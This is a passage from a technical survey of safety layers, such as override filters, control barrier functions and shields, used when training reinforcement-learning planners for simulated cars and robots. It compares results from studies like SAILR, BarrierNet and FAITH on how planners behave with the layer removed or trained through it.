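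The algorithm learns from an altered record, called the surrogate problem. In the real task, the backup policy takes over and brings the agent to safety, but the record ends the episode at the overridden proposal, with a reward of −1 and no further reward. The planner therefore gets no credit for what the backup policy does, unlike the planners that learned to provoke takeovers. It also loses all the reward it could still have earned, so the penalty for an intervention is larger when more reward remained.

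Training an agent on a surrogate problem, where each intervention ends the episode with a penalty, prepares it for the removal of the override layer only if it always has at least one action that doesn't trigger an intervention. Otherwise, it can reach a state where every action ends the episode, and the reward it collected on the way may outweigh the penalty. The advantage-based rule meets this condition because it intervenes only when an action's estimated risk exceeds the backup's, and the action with the lowest estimated risk is never riskier than the backup. An optimal policy for the surrogate problem then never triggers an intervention, so removing the override layer doesn't change its behavior.

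For a policy that is only nearly optimal, Wagener and colleagues prove that

risk without the mechanism ≤ Q(start, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

Here σ measures how far the risk estimate may fall short of being cautious, and ε measures how far the policy's return in the surrogate problem falls short of the best possible. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 the return can be as high as 100. Yet an ε of 1 makes the bound useless, because it then allows a risk of 1. A threshold η of 0.01 has the same effect. Nobody can normally verify that a neural network is this close to optimal, so the tests matter more than the theorem.

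Both tests use simulated robots, not cars. A point robot earns reward for circling fast but must stay in a region smaller than the circle, and a running robot called the half-cheetah must keep one part of its body within a height range. SAILR had far fewer safety violations during training than standard constrained methods, and after training most of its policies were safe without interventions.

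The exception was a half-cheetah trained with a simple rule that predicted the height only one action ahead. The rule prevented every violation in training, but the resulting policies were consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think it probably intervened in states where the agent had no acceptable action left. A rule based on planning several steps ahead produced safe policies. A layer can therefore prevent every violation in training and still leave the planner unsafe on its own, if it intervenes only after the mistake that led to the danger.

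### Driving planners with the layer off

Few studies seem to report how planners drive with the layer off. The most detailed recent results come from Xu and colleagues, who trained their ten unsafe policies further on the roundabout and the intersection. They kept the filter on during this training and penalised the policies in proportion to how much it changed the vehicle's next speed and steering angle. They then tested the policies without any filter. Before the extra training, the policies collided 0.89 times per kilometre.

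| Further training | Collisions per km in training | Collisions per km afterwards, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, original reward | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| No filter, reward based on the filter's safety condition | 0.96 | About 0.04 |
| Filter that checks one step ahead, with penalty | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Xu and colleagues' filter, with penalty | 0 | 0.04 |

The filter checks whether every vehicle could still brake safely to a standstill. As with the half-cheetah, training with the filter that looked further ahead produced a policy that was safer once the filter was removed. The number of vehicles reaching their exits per second rose from 0.86 to 1.02, so the policies didn't become safe by stopping. When the filter was turned back on, it changed 6.1% of actions instead of 13.7%. Still, 0.04 collisions per kilometre is one every 25 km, in simulated traffic where all the vehicles cooperate.

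With a reward based on the same safety condition, the policies were about as safe without any filter (second row of the table). The planner probably improved because of the detailed feedback on its proposals, while the filter itself prevented collisions during training.

These results are the opposite of those from the lane-change study by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in which planners trained with a mask caused collisions in about a quarter of scenarios once it was removed. Both causes of dependence were present in that study, since the planners had trained with the mask from the start and were not penalised for relying on it. Xu and colleagues' policies had already collided often before the filter was added, and they were penalised for every correction. In the safety-cage experiment by Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, the network drove safely with the cages off, probably because it had been rewarded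 for keeping a headway well inside the cages' limit.

The studies differ in too many other ways to show which factor mattered most. Xu and colleagues did not report results for a planner trained with the filter but no penalty, or for one trained behind the filter from the start. Those two runs would show whether a planner needs the penalty, the early collisions or both to manage without the override layer.

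## When training behind a permanent layer costs nothing

If nobody will ever switch the safety layer off, how the planner drives without it matters less. A permanent layer is part of how the vehicle responds to commands, so a planner trained without it has in effect practised on a different vehicle. Its plans may be good until the layer changes them. This is an argument for training through the layer, and Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that, under ideal conditions, the planner loses no performance by doing so.

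### The theorem and its proof

Oh and colleagues compare two problems. In the first, a learner must find the policy with the highest return among those that avoid failure states, such as collisions, with probability 1. No practical algorithm can solve this problem directly. In the second, the learner may propose any action a in state s, and a filter φ turns it into the executed action φ(s, a), which determines the reward and the next state. This second problem is called the filtered Markov decision process, after the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. Its reward has no penalty for overrides.

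The safe set contains the states from which the vehicle can still avoid failure forever, and an action counts as safe if it can only lead to states in that set. Suppose a car that brakes at 4 m/s² is 20 m from a wall and can't steer around it. At 10 m/s it needs 12.5 m to stop, so it is in the safe set. At 15 m/s it needs about 28 m, so it is outside the set even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

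A perfect filter always executes a safe action and leaves every safe proposal unchanged. The second requirement is about permissiveness, or how many of the safe actions a filter lets through. A filter that never lets a parked car move may be safe, but it is not permissive.

If the filter is perfect and training always starts in the safe set, the theorem guarantees three things. The vehicle stays safe throughout training, whatever the algorithm does. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered problem. The best policy for the filtered problem, run through the same filter, achieves the same return as the best safe policy.

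The proof of the last part is short. In both problems, the best achievable return V(s) satisfies an equation of the form

V(s) = max [ reward + γ · (average V of the next state) ]

The first problem takes the maximum over the safe actions, and the second takes it over all proposals after filtering. For example, a projection layer that enforces a limit of 1 m/s² turns proposals of −4, 0, 1 and 3 into −4, 0, 1 and 1. The filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces each unsafe one with a safe one, so both maxima are over the same set of actions and the two equations are identical. With γ below 1, such an equation has only one solution, so the best returns are equal.

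A similar result holds for near-optimal policies. If a policy's return in the filtered problem is at most ε below the best possible, its return when run through the same filter is at most ε below that of the best safe policy.

By the same reasoning, a filter can block some safe actions as well as all unsafe ones without hurting performance, as long as it always passes an action that the best safe policy would take. It also doesn't matter whether the layer projects a blocked action or brakes, provided the substitute is safe.

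However, the theorem covers only the actions the vehicle executes. A planner can be optimal even if it always proposes 3 m/s² and the layer cuts that to 1 m/s², so action aliasing can still occur, and planners may still crash once the layer is removed. The theorem's benchmark is also the best safe policy, which may make less progress than a policy without the safety constraint.

### Tests with a simulated robot car

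Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, using a small two-wheel-drive robot. In the Goal task, the robot has to reach a target without touching four pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a walled square.

They built two filters around a learned fallback policy. One uses a neural network to estimate whether the robot is still safe. The other simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the robot can come safely to a stop. Nothing else moves in these tasks, so a stationary robot stays safe.

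Over five training runs per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The network-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either SAC with episodes that end at a violation or constrained policy optimization (CPO), which allows a budget of violations. Final returns with the filters matched or exceeded those of both unfiltered methods. In the Circle task, the simulating filter gave the highest return, probably because the reward pushes the robot towards the wall and the filter spared it many failed attempts. The theorem predicts only equal returns once training has converged, not this advantage.

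The violation counts don't reflect the training needed to make the filter. Its fallback policy trained for two million steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the tasks. Engineers can reuse the filter for other tasks, but only while the vehicle's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

### A game in which overrides are costly

*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to two competing players. Two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 m field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. If the robots collide, the one closing in faster is at fault.

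The researchers measured success by exploitability, which is how far a policy's result against its worst possible opponent falls below the result that perfect play guarantees. That guaranteed result, called the value of the game, is zero in a symmetric game. The researchers approximated the worst opponent by the strongest one in a pool of nine training methods, and measured its net win rate (wins minus losses, divided by games played). The strongest opponent had a net win rate of 0.11 against the policies trained through the filter, and 0.54 to 0.75 against the others. Without draws, that means winning about 56 games in 100, compared with 77 to 88. An opponent trained specifically to beat these policies might do better, so the true exploitability could be higher.

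The most useful comparison for driving adds the same filter to finished policies that trained without it. The table shows win rates from a second version of the game, in which one robot attacks and the other defends:

| Training method | Win rate without the filter | Win rate with the filter in use |
|---|---|---|
| Through the filter | Not tested | 77.5% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% |
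| Adaptive penalty for violations | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| CPO | 22.3% | 30.6% |

Adding the filter after training made three of the four methods lose more often. In the symmetric game, adding it changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points, though it made play safer. According to *Turning Safety into Competence*, policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions in some states and perform worse when it corrects them, while policies trained with it learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. The paper gives no override counts, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

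The explanation is plausible because a robot can lose the game if the filter slows or stabilizes it at the wrong moment, so the ordinary reward already penalizes overrides. A car following another in steady traffic loses no reward when a projection layer trims its acceleration, so training would push it much less toward the same habit.

The filter in these experiments also didn't prevent all violations, and robots trained through it committed them in about 10% of symmetric games. In ten attacking trials against a human, the physical robot scored seven times and stayed safe eight times. The best alternative scored five times, too small a difference to be strong evidence that either method is better. The two-player theorem also assumes that both players play safely, although the simulated pool included reckless opponents.

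### FAITH: a reward with no safety term

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a task policy on task reward alone and left safety to a learned filter, a neural network that adds a correction to each action the policy proposes. The filter's training balances the size of the correction against the worst violation that a second network predicts. When no safe action exists, ordinary projection has no solution, but the filter is meant to minimize the predicted harm.

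Their simplest test resembles a car on a straight road. A point can accelerate or brake at up to 1 unit and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest 2 units away, so safety and reward conflict. Starting from states where safety was possible, the policy stayed safe in every test and earned an average return of −220.6, compared with −219.4 for the exact solution. It moved along the limit of the safe set and braked near it, as expected from the earlier argument about active constraints.

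To isolate the effect of training through the filter, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a task policy trained without the filter's corrections. Its return fell to −230.5 in the straight-line task and from 19.2 to 9.0 in a version of the Circle task. A policy trained from scratch through the finished filter reached 18.5, so most of the benefit came from experiencing the corrections and didn't require the filter to be learning at the same time.

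They also used FAITH to train a simulated humanoid with 29 joints to walk near zones it must not enter. The humanoid stayed out in 99.95% of trials and kept 97% of the return of an unfiltered policy, which stayed out in only 80%. Simpler barrier-function filters, added after training, kept 86–90% of the return at the same level of safety. With a slightly looser setting, though, one of these filters matched FAITH's return and kept the humanoid out in 99.71% of trials.

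Zhang and colleagues use the theorem by Oh and colleagues to show that a perfect filter would lose nothing, but they state that their learned filter has no such guarantee.

### Shrinking corrections on a drifting car

One of these studies, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025), concerns a car. The planner controls a simulated car that drifts around a bend with its rear tyres sliding. It proposes how sharply the path should curve and estimates road friction ten times a second. The filter looks ten steps ahead and adjusts the curvature to keep the car within 1.5 m of the path and roughly aligned with it.

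The learning algorithm stores the planner's own proposal and doesn't penalize corrections. Even so, plots of three training episodes show the corrections shrinking. In the early episode, the filter changed the curvature heavily, but the car still drifted so far off the path that the episode ended early. In the late episode, the filter corrected little.

The reward probably explains much of this. It penalizes heading error and distance from the path, so the driving it rewards most stays well inside the filter's limits, and a planner needs fewer corrections as it improves. Random exploration also decreases during training. If it decays at every decision, as the published settings suggest, it could fall to about 7% of its starting level over the full 3,000 episodes, which would shrink the corrections even without better planning. Zhou and colleagues don't count overrides, so the effects of better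 planning and less exploration are hard to separate.

In tests, the planner with the filter had a 26% smaller mean distance from the path and a 42% smaller mean heading error than the planner trained and tested without one. The filter also smooths the curvature, so it can change a safe proposal and isn't perfect in the theorem's sense. Zhou and colleagues suggest removing the filter after training to save computing time but report no test of this.

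### The theorem's conditions on the road

The definition of a safe action is too strict for traffic because it requires every possible next state to be safe. Another driver could always swerve, so almost no action on a busy motorway would qualify. Engineers can restrict the definition to reasonable behaviour by other drivers, as RSS does, but then the guarantee holds only when they behave reasonably. The touchdown game's rule about fault is a similar concession. The theorem also doesn't cover a car that is already outside the safe set, for example because someone cut in.

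A filter that passes dangerous actions breaks the safety guarantee, and training can make the damage worse. Zhang and colleagues trained planners for their straight-line task through barrier-function filters that ignored the limit on acceleration:

| Filter used in training and testing | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | −219.4 | 100% |
| Wrong model, cautious setting | −241.4 | 99.95% |
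| Wrong model, permissive setting | −187.5 | 0% |

With the permissive setting, the planner received more reward than the best safe policy and violated the limit in every episode. Its reward was higher in the unsafe region, and the filter no longer kept the planner out.

Safety on the road depends a lot on whether the simulator has the same error as the layer's model. If the simulated traffic is more realistic than that model, gaps in the layer cause collisions during training, and a collision penalty teaches the planner to avoid them. If both wrongly assume that other drivers never brake harder than a certain value, the planner can drive as close to them as that assumption allows without ever crashing in simulation.

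If the layer is stricter than safety requires, the planner still learns the best driving that the layer permits, but this may be worse than the best safe driving. In the earlier following-gap illustration, if 40 m were safe and the layer enforced 60 m, the lowest cost that training could reach would rise from 62.5 to 75. If the best gap for the planner were 70 m anyway, the extra strictness would make no difference.

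A layer that learns its model from experience can also stay stricter than necessary. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an action may look unsafe only because the model is uncertain about it. If the layer blocks that action, the system never collects the data that would show it to be safe. More cautious training can then prevent the learner from finding a faster or safer route.

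The effect of changing the layer after training depends on whether the new layer is stricter or looser. A stricter layer keeps the vehicle safe, but the planner will face corrections it never trained with, and the touchdown and Circle results suggest that this can substantially reduce performance. A looser layer lets through proposals that the old one would have overridden. If the new layer is still valid, the result is at worst lower performance.

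A mismatch can arise even when the software stays the same. The theorem assumes that the planner knows the full state, and in the touchdown game the planner and the filter received the same observations, but override layers in cars often use separate sensors. If the layer's radar detects a car that the planner's cameras miss, the override looks random to the planner, which can't learn to anticipate it.

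Incomplete training is a milder problem, because a planner that falls slightly short of the optimum in the filtered simulation falls equally short behind the filter on the road. This holds only if the simulation matches the road. The theorem also doesn't show that a large neural network will get close to the optimum, though Markgraf and colleagues did not see this problem in their tasks, none of which involved driving.

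### When the planner and the layer stop failing independently

Safety engineers call this kind of design a doer/checker architecture, with the planner as the doer and the override layer as the checker. It is appealing because both parts have to fail before anything goes wrong. If each fails independently once in a thousand hard situations, both fail together once in a million.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that engineers can't assume two programs fail independently, even if separate teams wrote them, because some situations are harder than others for any program. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and the planner and the layer each fail independently in a tenth of those and nowhere else. Each then fails once in a thousand situations, but they fail together once in ten thousand, a hundred times as often as they would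 if their failures were independent across all situations.

Further training can change the overlap. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested five successive versions of a learned driver in 2,400 scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator. They replayed each crash with a LiDAR-based monitor that could brake in the last two seconds. Coverage is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented:

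| Version and traffic | Crashes per km, driver alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second version, normal traffic | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Fifth version, normal traffic | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Second version, twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Fifth version, twice the vehicles | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The fifth version was a better driver, but the crashes it still caused were harder for the monitor to prevent. With twice as many vehicles, it crashed 26% less often on its own and 18% more often with the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, but they stress that their driver was immature and that the numbers won't carry over to real cars.

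This driver trained without the monitor, so training through a layer did not cause the loss of coverage. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using the monitor's alerts in training would make the loss worse, but leave the question open. It could also reduce the loss. A planner that trains behind a layer, with a penalty for collisions, is penalized only for the mistakes that the layer misses. Its remaining mistakes may be mostly ones that the layer can handle, which would raise coverage. This benefit disappears wherever the simulator doesn't expose the layer's gaps.

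Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) propose a thought experiment for such designs, in which the doer knows the full design and tries to compromise safety in the worst possible way. If the doer could succeed, it is safety-relevant and needs engineering to a correspondingly high standard. A planner has no such intention, but reinforcement learning through the layer searches for behaviour that the layer permits and the reward favours. The assumption is therefore less far-fetched for a planner trained with the layer than for one trained without it.

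A layer without faults would pass this test. Littlewood and Rushby show that if one channel is simple enough that it might be perfect, the probability that the system fails in a given situation is at most p_A × p_B, where p_A is the probability that the complex channel fails in that situation and p_B is the probability that the simple one has any fault. If a planner makes a dangerous proposal in one situation in a thousand and the layer has a 1% chance of being faulty, the bound is one in 100,000. If the planner has learned to rely on the layer and makes a dangerous proposal in half of all situations, the bound rises to one in 200, and nearly all the protection comes from the layer.

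The bound also requires that the planner be no more likely to fail when the layer has a fault than when it doesn't. Training through a faulty layer can violate this condition, because the planner may learn to use the fault.

A simple layer is easier to verify, but it usually has to be strict, because recognizing more of the safe actions takes a more detailed model of the scene. *Certified Control* (2021) proposes a way around this. The main controller supplies evidence that its action is safe, and a small monitor checks the evidence without interpreting the scene itself. The sensor data is authenticated so that the controller can't alter the measurements before they reach the monitor. But a planner trained through such a monitor would earn reward for evidence that passes the check, so the check would have to be sound even against evidence selected to pass it.

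Engineers who train a planner through a permanent safety layer can still keep it competent without the layer by penalizing it whenever the layer corrects it. In the quadrotor experiments, a well-chosen penalty did this while barely lowering the score with the filter on. This retraining changes which mistakes remain, so Terrosi and colleagues recommend testing the planner and monitor together after every change to the planner.

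## Safety layers trained jointly with the planner

In the last section, the safety layer was part of the simulator, so the planners learned about it only by proposing actions and seeing what reward followed. Engineers can instead make the layer the last stage of the planner's neural network. During training, the algorithm measures the error at the network's output, then works backwards (backpropagation) to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter that error. If the layer's output has a derivative, this calculation can continue through the layer into the planner. Training can then fit the planner to the layer, and even fit some of the layer's settings to the data.

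Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, built such a layer from control barrier functions, which earlier sections mentioned only briefly.

### A control barrier function for braking

Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle at speed v, and z is the distance to a point 2 m behind that vehicle. The safety rule is a headway of at least 1.8 seconds, the value that Xiao and colleagues use for merging traffic. The following function is positive when the car has room to spare and zero at the limit:

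b = z − 1.8v

A layer that waited until b reached zero would act too late. At 20 m/s, stopping b from falling any further would take braking of 20/1.8 = 11.1 m/s², more than most cars can manage. A control barrier function therefore limits how fast b may fall, and the limit tightens as b shrinks:

rate of change of b ≥ −p · b

where p is a positive number. If p is 1 per second, b may fall at 12 m/s when it is 12 m, at 1 m/s when it is 1 m, and not at all when it is zero. So b can approach zero but never cross it.

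The distance z shrinks at the rate v, and the acceleration u changes the speed, so b changes at the rate −v − 1.8u. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ (p · b − v)/1.8

The rule about distance and speed is now a limit on acceleration, which the layer can apply at every step. When the car is travelling at 10 m/s and is 30 m from the stopping point, b is 12 m. With p = 1, the car may then accelerate at up to 1.1 m/s².

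The value of p determines how early the layer acts. If the planner keeps proposing to hold 20 m/s, the layer slows the car as follows:

| p (per second) | Distance at which braking starts | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76 m | 3.9 m/s² |
| 1 | 56 m | 5.3 m/s² |
| 2 | 46 m | 6.8 m/s² |
| 5 | 40 m | 8.4 m/s² |

All four settings preserve the headway of 1.8 seconds, provided the brakes are strong enough.

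The formal definition includes that proviso, since a function b is a control barrier function only if at least one available control satisfies the condition in every safe state. *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, makes the safety of its whole method depend on this. The headway rule can fail to meet this requirement. If the car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², then above 14.4 m/s (52 km/h) no available control satisfies the condition at the limit. Engineers would need a rule in which the required distance grows with the square of the speed, as it does in RSS.

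Some rules need an extra stage. If b were the distance z, its rate of change would be −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the layer would have nothing to limit. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the same kind of condition twice, first to b and then to the amount by which b satisfies the first condition. The acceleration appears in the second stage. Each stage has its own p, and the result is called a high-order control barrier function.

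### The nearest permitted action and its derivative

The layer has to find the permitted control closest to the planner's proposal, u_ref. It does this with a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints:

minimize (u − u_ref)² subject to the barrier condition and the limits of the controls

When acceleration is the only variable and the barrier condition is the only constraint, the solution is the smaller of the proposal and the limit c = (p · b − v)/1.8. Its derivatives depend on which of the two is smaller. If the proposal is below c, a small change in the proposal changes the output by the same amount, and p has no effect. If the proposal is above c, a small change in it has no effect, but a small increase in p raises the output by b/1.8 times that increase.

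These derivatives determine what training changes. Suppose the car is again travelling at 10 m/s, 30 m from the stopping point. The planner proposes 3 m/s², the layer with p = 1 cuts this to 1.1 m/s², and the recorded expert accelerated at 2 m/s². Training raises p towards 1.13, the value at which the layer permits exactly 2 m/s². If the expert had held a steady speed, training would have lowered p towards 0.83. In both cases the planner would keep proposing 3 m/s², because none of the error is passed back to the proposal.

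With several controls and constraints, the solution is no longer a choice between two numbers. Xiao and colleagues use a method from OptNet, an earlier optimization layer for neural networks. If the constraints are written as Gu ≤ h, the solution satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which include

H(u − u_ref) + Gᵀλ = 0

λᵢ(Gu − h)ᵢ = 0 for each constraint i

H sets the penalty for changing each control, and each λᵢ is a multiplier like the one in the following-gap example. If an input to the layer changes slightly, u and λ must change so that both equations still hold. Differentiating the equations gives a linear system, and solving it gives the change in u. The training algorithm doesn't need to retrace the solver's steps.

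### BarrierNet in merging traffic

BarrierNet learns the proposal u_ref, the cost weights H and the values of p. All three can depend on what the vehicle currently observes, so the layer can act early in one situation and late in another. The safety function b, the model of how the vehicle responds and the control limits remain fixed. According to the paper's safety theorem, b then never becomes negative if the vehicle starts in a safe state and the values of p are positive and do not change arbitrarily steeply with the observation. This holds however well or badly the network has learned.

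Xiao and colleagues tested this on simulated cars merging from two roads. The network imitated one of two expert controllers. The first minimizes a mix of travel time and energy use, but needs about 30 seconds of computation, compared with less than 0.01 seconds for BarrierNet. The second is faster to compute and keeps some distance from the headway limit. They trained ten models on each expert and compared them with ordinary networks without a safety layer.

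With the more cautious expert, BarrierNet always kept a headway of at least 1.8 seconds, while the ordinary networks sometimes fell below it. The optimal expert drove exactly at the limit from about six seconds into the manoeuvre, and BarrierNet's headway then dipped slightly below 1.8 seconds. The theorem assumes that the barrier condition holds at every instant, but the layer computes a new control only at intervals, so a small error between steps can cause a violation when the car has no margin.

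In a second test, a wheeled robot had to steer around a circular obstacle. A barrier filter with a fixed p kept the robot safe but acted too early, pushing it much farther out than the expert's path. BarrierNet stayed close to that path. When the researchers enlarged the obstacle after training, both layers still prevented collisions, but the ordinary network drove the robot into it.

### Whether training can loosen the layer

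BarrierNet makes p adjustable because a fixed barrier often keeps a vehicle farther from danger than it needs to be. Training can't move the limit. The effect of p on the output is b/1.8, which shrinks to zero as the car reaches the limit, so training on an expert who tailgates can't make the layer permit a headway of 1.7 seconds. Before the car reaches the limit, however, what the layer allows depends on the training data. If the expert brakes late, p rises and the layer brakes late too.

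The theorem holds for both p = 0.5 and p = 5, but its assumptions fail more easily when p is large. In the table, p = 5 requires braking at 8.4 m/s², which is impossible for a car that can only brake at 8 m/s². If the layer recalculates every 0.1 seconds, b can lose a fraction 0.1p of its value before the next correction, so b can become negative within one step when p is above 10. An unexpectedly slippery road is also more dangerous for a car that starts braking at 40 m than for one that starts at 76 m. Joint training can therefore weaken the protection in practice without contradicting the theorem.

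In the merging experiments, p fell when the barrier condition became active, so the trained layer became stricter close to the limit. Engineers can cap p. Xiao and colleagues suggest producing it with a smooth function such as a sigmoid, which has a maximum. That maximum could be set based on the brakes and the step length instead of learned from data.

### Driving from camera images

BarrierNet received the exact positions and speeds of the other vehicles. In *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave the network only the image from a front camera. From this image, the network estimates the car's position in the lane, its heading, its speed and steering angle, and the location of an obstacle. It also produces the proposal and the values of p. The barrier layer then computes the acceleration and steering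 rate. The training set contained about 400,000 images, which the researchers generated by extending two hours of real driving with a simulator. An expert controller with access to the true positions supplied the correct controls.

In simulated tests with a parked car in the road, the results were:

| Version | Crash rate | Smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier layer | 53% | 0.43 m |
| Barrier layer, positions estimated from the camera | 28% | 0.55 m |
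| Barrier layer, true positions | 3% | 0.61 m |

The barrier layer roughly halved the crash rate, and supplying correct positions removed most of the remaining crashes. The layer's guarantee applies to the scene as the network estimates it. Errors in the obstacle's sideways position were the most harmful because they can place the obstacle on the wrong side of the car, which makes the layer steer away from empty road. Xiao and colleagues attribute the last 3% to the gaps between control steps and to differences between the layer's vehicle model and the simulated car.

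The system was also tested on a full-size Lexus on a snow-covered track, mostly with virtual obstacles inserted into the camera image. The car with the barrier layer left more clearance and corrected a proposal that would not have avoided a car ahead. These were individual runs, so they give no crash rate. In one, the tyres slipped in the snow at the roadside and the car returned to its lane slowly, even with the steering wheel fully turned. The layer's vehicle model has no term for sliding tyres.

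The program also has no solution, and so nothing to differentiate, when the car is too close to an obstacle to satisfy the barrier condition within its braking and steering limits. This can happen often early in training, when the network's outputs are still poor. Xiao and colleagues therefore relaxed or removed the control limits during training, relied on the expert's examples to stay within them, and restored them afterwards. They acknowledge that an unfamiliar input can still make the program infeasible, and suggest another barrier condition to keep the car out of states where this happens.

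Two of the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained varied p quite differently while passing an obstacle, so the training data evidently didn't determine how early the barrier should act. The layer's output also tended to differ from the planner's proposal near obstacles, and the researchers say that avoiding this would require better proposals. This matches the acceleration example, where an active constraint keeps the training error from reaching the proposal.

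### The safeguard in the policy or in the environment

Markgraf and colleagues studied this problem for reinforcement learning, comparing two designs that use the same projection. In the first, the projection is part of the environment, and the algorithm treats the planner's raw proposal as the action. In the second, the projection is part of the policy. The algorithm treats the corrected action as the planner's own and differentiates through the projection.

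They prove that the best achievable return is the same for both designs. In each, the planner proposes an action based on the state, the projection turns the proposal into a safe action, and that action leads to the next state and a reward. The designs differ only in whether the projection counts as the end of the planner or the start of the environment, so the same network parameters produce the same driving. The second design can't contain a better safe policy that the first can't express, because every safe action is its own projection. The proof assumes that the safe set has no dents or holes, so that each proposal has exactly one nearest safe action.

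Equal optima don't mean equal learning. The difference appears in algorithms with a deterministic policy, which always chooses the same action in a given state. Markgraf and colleagues used one called TD3. It improves the policy by asking the critic which change to the action would raise the return. When the projection is part of the policy, the algorithm multiplies the critic's answer by the projection's Jacobian, a matrix that shows how the safe action moves when the proposal moves. For one active limit, the Jacobian is

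J = I − n nᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every direction unchanged, and n is the unit vector pointing straight out through the limit. Multiplying by J deletes the part of any change that lies along n.

If the layer limits only the acceleration, the critic's gradient for steering still reaches the planner. If a steering limit is also active, J is zero and the planner learns nothing from that state.

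This is the backpropagation form of action aliasing. An imperfect critic can reduce aliasing when the layer is in the environment, but no critic can do so when the layer is in the policy, because the zero comes from the geometry of the projection. Penalizing corrections in the reward doesn't restore the missing direction either, because the algorithm also multiplies that signal by J.

The remedy therefore has to bypass the projection. Earlier work added the squared distance between the proposal and the safe action directly to the policy's training loss. This pulls an unsafe proposal towards the edge of the safe set, but the pull vanishes there, and the loss doesn't account for later steps. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic, the penalty critic, which estimates the discounted sum of all future corrections a proposal will cause. Training lowers this estimate by changing the raw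 proposal, without passing through J. In their illustration, the penalty critic moved the policy into the interior of the safe set, while the distance loss left it at the edge.

The two designs are identical for A2C, whose policy is stochastic. A2C makes a proposal more likely if the outcome was better than expected, and its critic estimates only the value of states. Neither step requires the Jacobian, so the parameters of the two versions stay equal at every update.

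The TD3 experiments used the four tasks described earlier, none of which involves driving. Each version was trained seven times. The table shows average returns, using the best of four penalty weights for each remedy. Values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
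| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Path around obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, differentiating through the layer was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs never converged. At least one of the two policy versions with a remedy always matched or outperformed the penalized environment version, according to the paper's statistical tests. The penalty critic worked best where safety and performance are mostly compatible, while the distance loss worked best on the obstacle task, where caution lengthens the path.

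Higher returns didn't always come with fewer overrides. Backpropagating through a safety layer aims to improve the action the layer outputs, which doesn't necessarily make the planner's proposal safe. On the quadrotor task, the best penalty-critic version triggered an average of 135 corrections per test, compared with 46 for the best version with a reward penalty. On the energy task, the averages were about 12 for the penalty critic and 3 for the reward penalty, although the penalty critic had the better return. On the obstacle task, the reward penalty had more corrections, with 80 compared with 44 for the distance loss.

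Training with the layer in the policy also took between 3.6 and 12.5 times as long as training with it in the environment, depending on how complicated the projection was. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (2026) still describes efficient and reliable integration of these layers as a central challenge. Markgraf and colleagues recommend starting with the environment version and using the policy version with a remedy where the gain justifies the computing time.

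### A shield with a learned safety critic

A barrier layer needs a formula for safety, but some failures are hard to express as a formula. For example, a walking robot may fall half a second after it stumbles. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained networks to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay on its feet for the next 25 control steps, or 0.5 seconds. The layer uses this prediction in place of b and requires that the predicted safety not decrease too quickly.

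The researchers approximate the requirement with a single linear constraint, a · u ≥ c, where a is the direction in which changing the action most improves predicted safety. With only one constraint, the quadratic program has an explicit solution, so the layer needs no solver:

u* = u₀ + a · max(0, c − a · u₀)/(|a|² + σ²/λ)

u₀ is the proposal, σ measures how much several independently trained critics disagree, and λ sets the penalty for falling short of the constraint. If the critics agree perfectly, σ is zero and the layer performs an ordinary projection. If σ²/λ equals |a|², the layer makes only half that correction.

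The shield is therefore weaker when the critics are uncertain, which is often when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation. Ju and colleagues partly compensate by giving more weight to the most pessimistic critics. The softer correction also affects training, because a half correction keeps roughly half of the gradient along a, whereas an exact projection would remove all of it. Ju and colleagues also add an "anticipation loss", which trains the planner to propose what the shield would have produced, much like the distance loss above.

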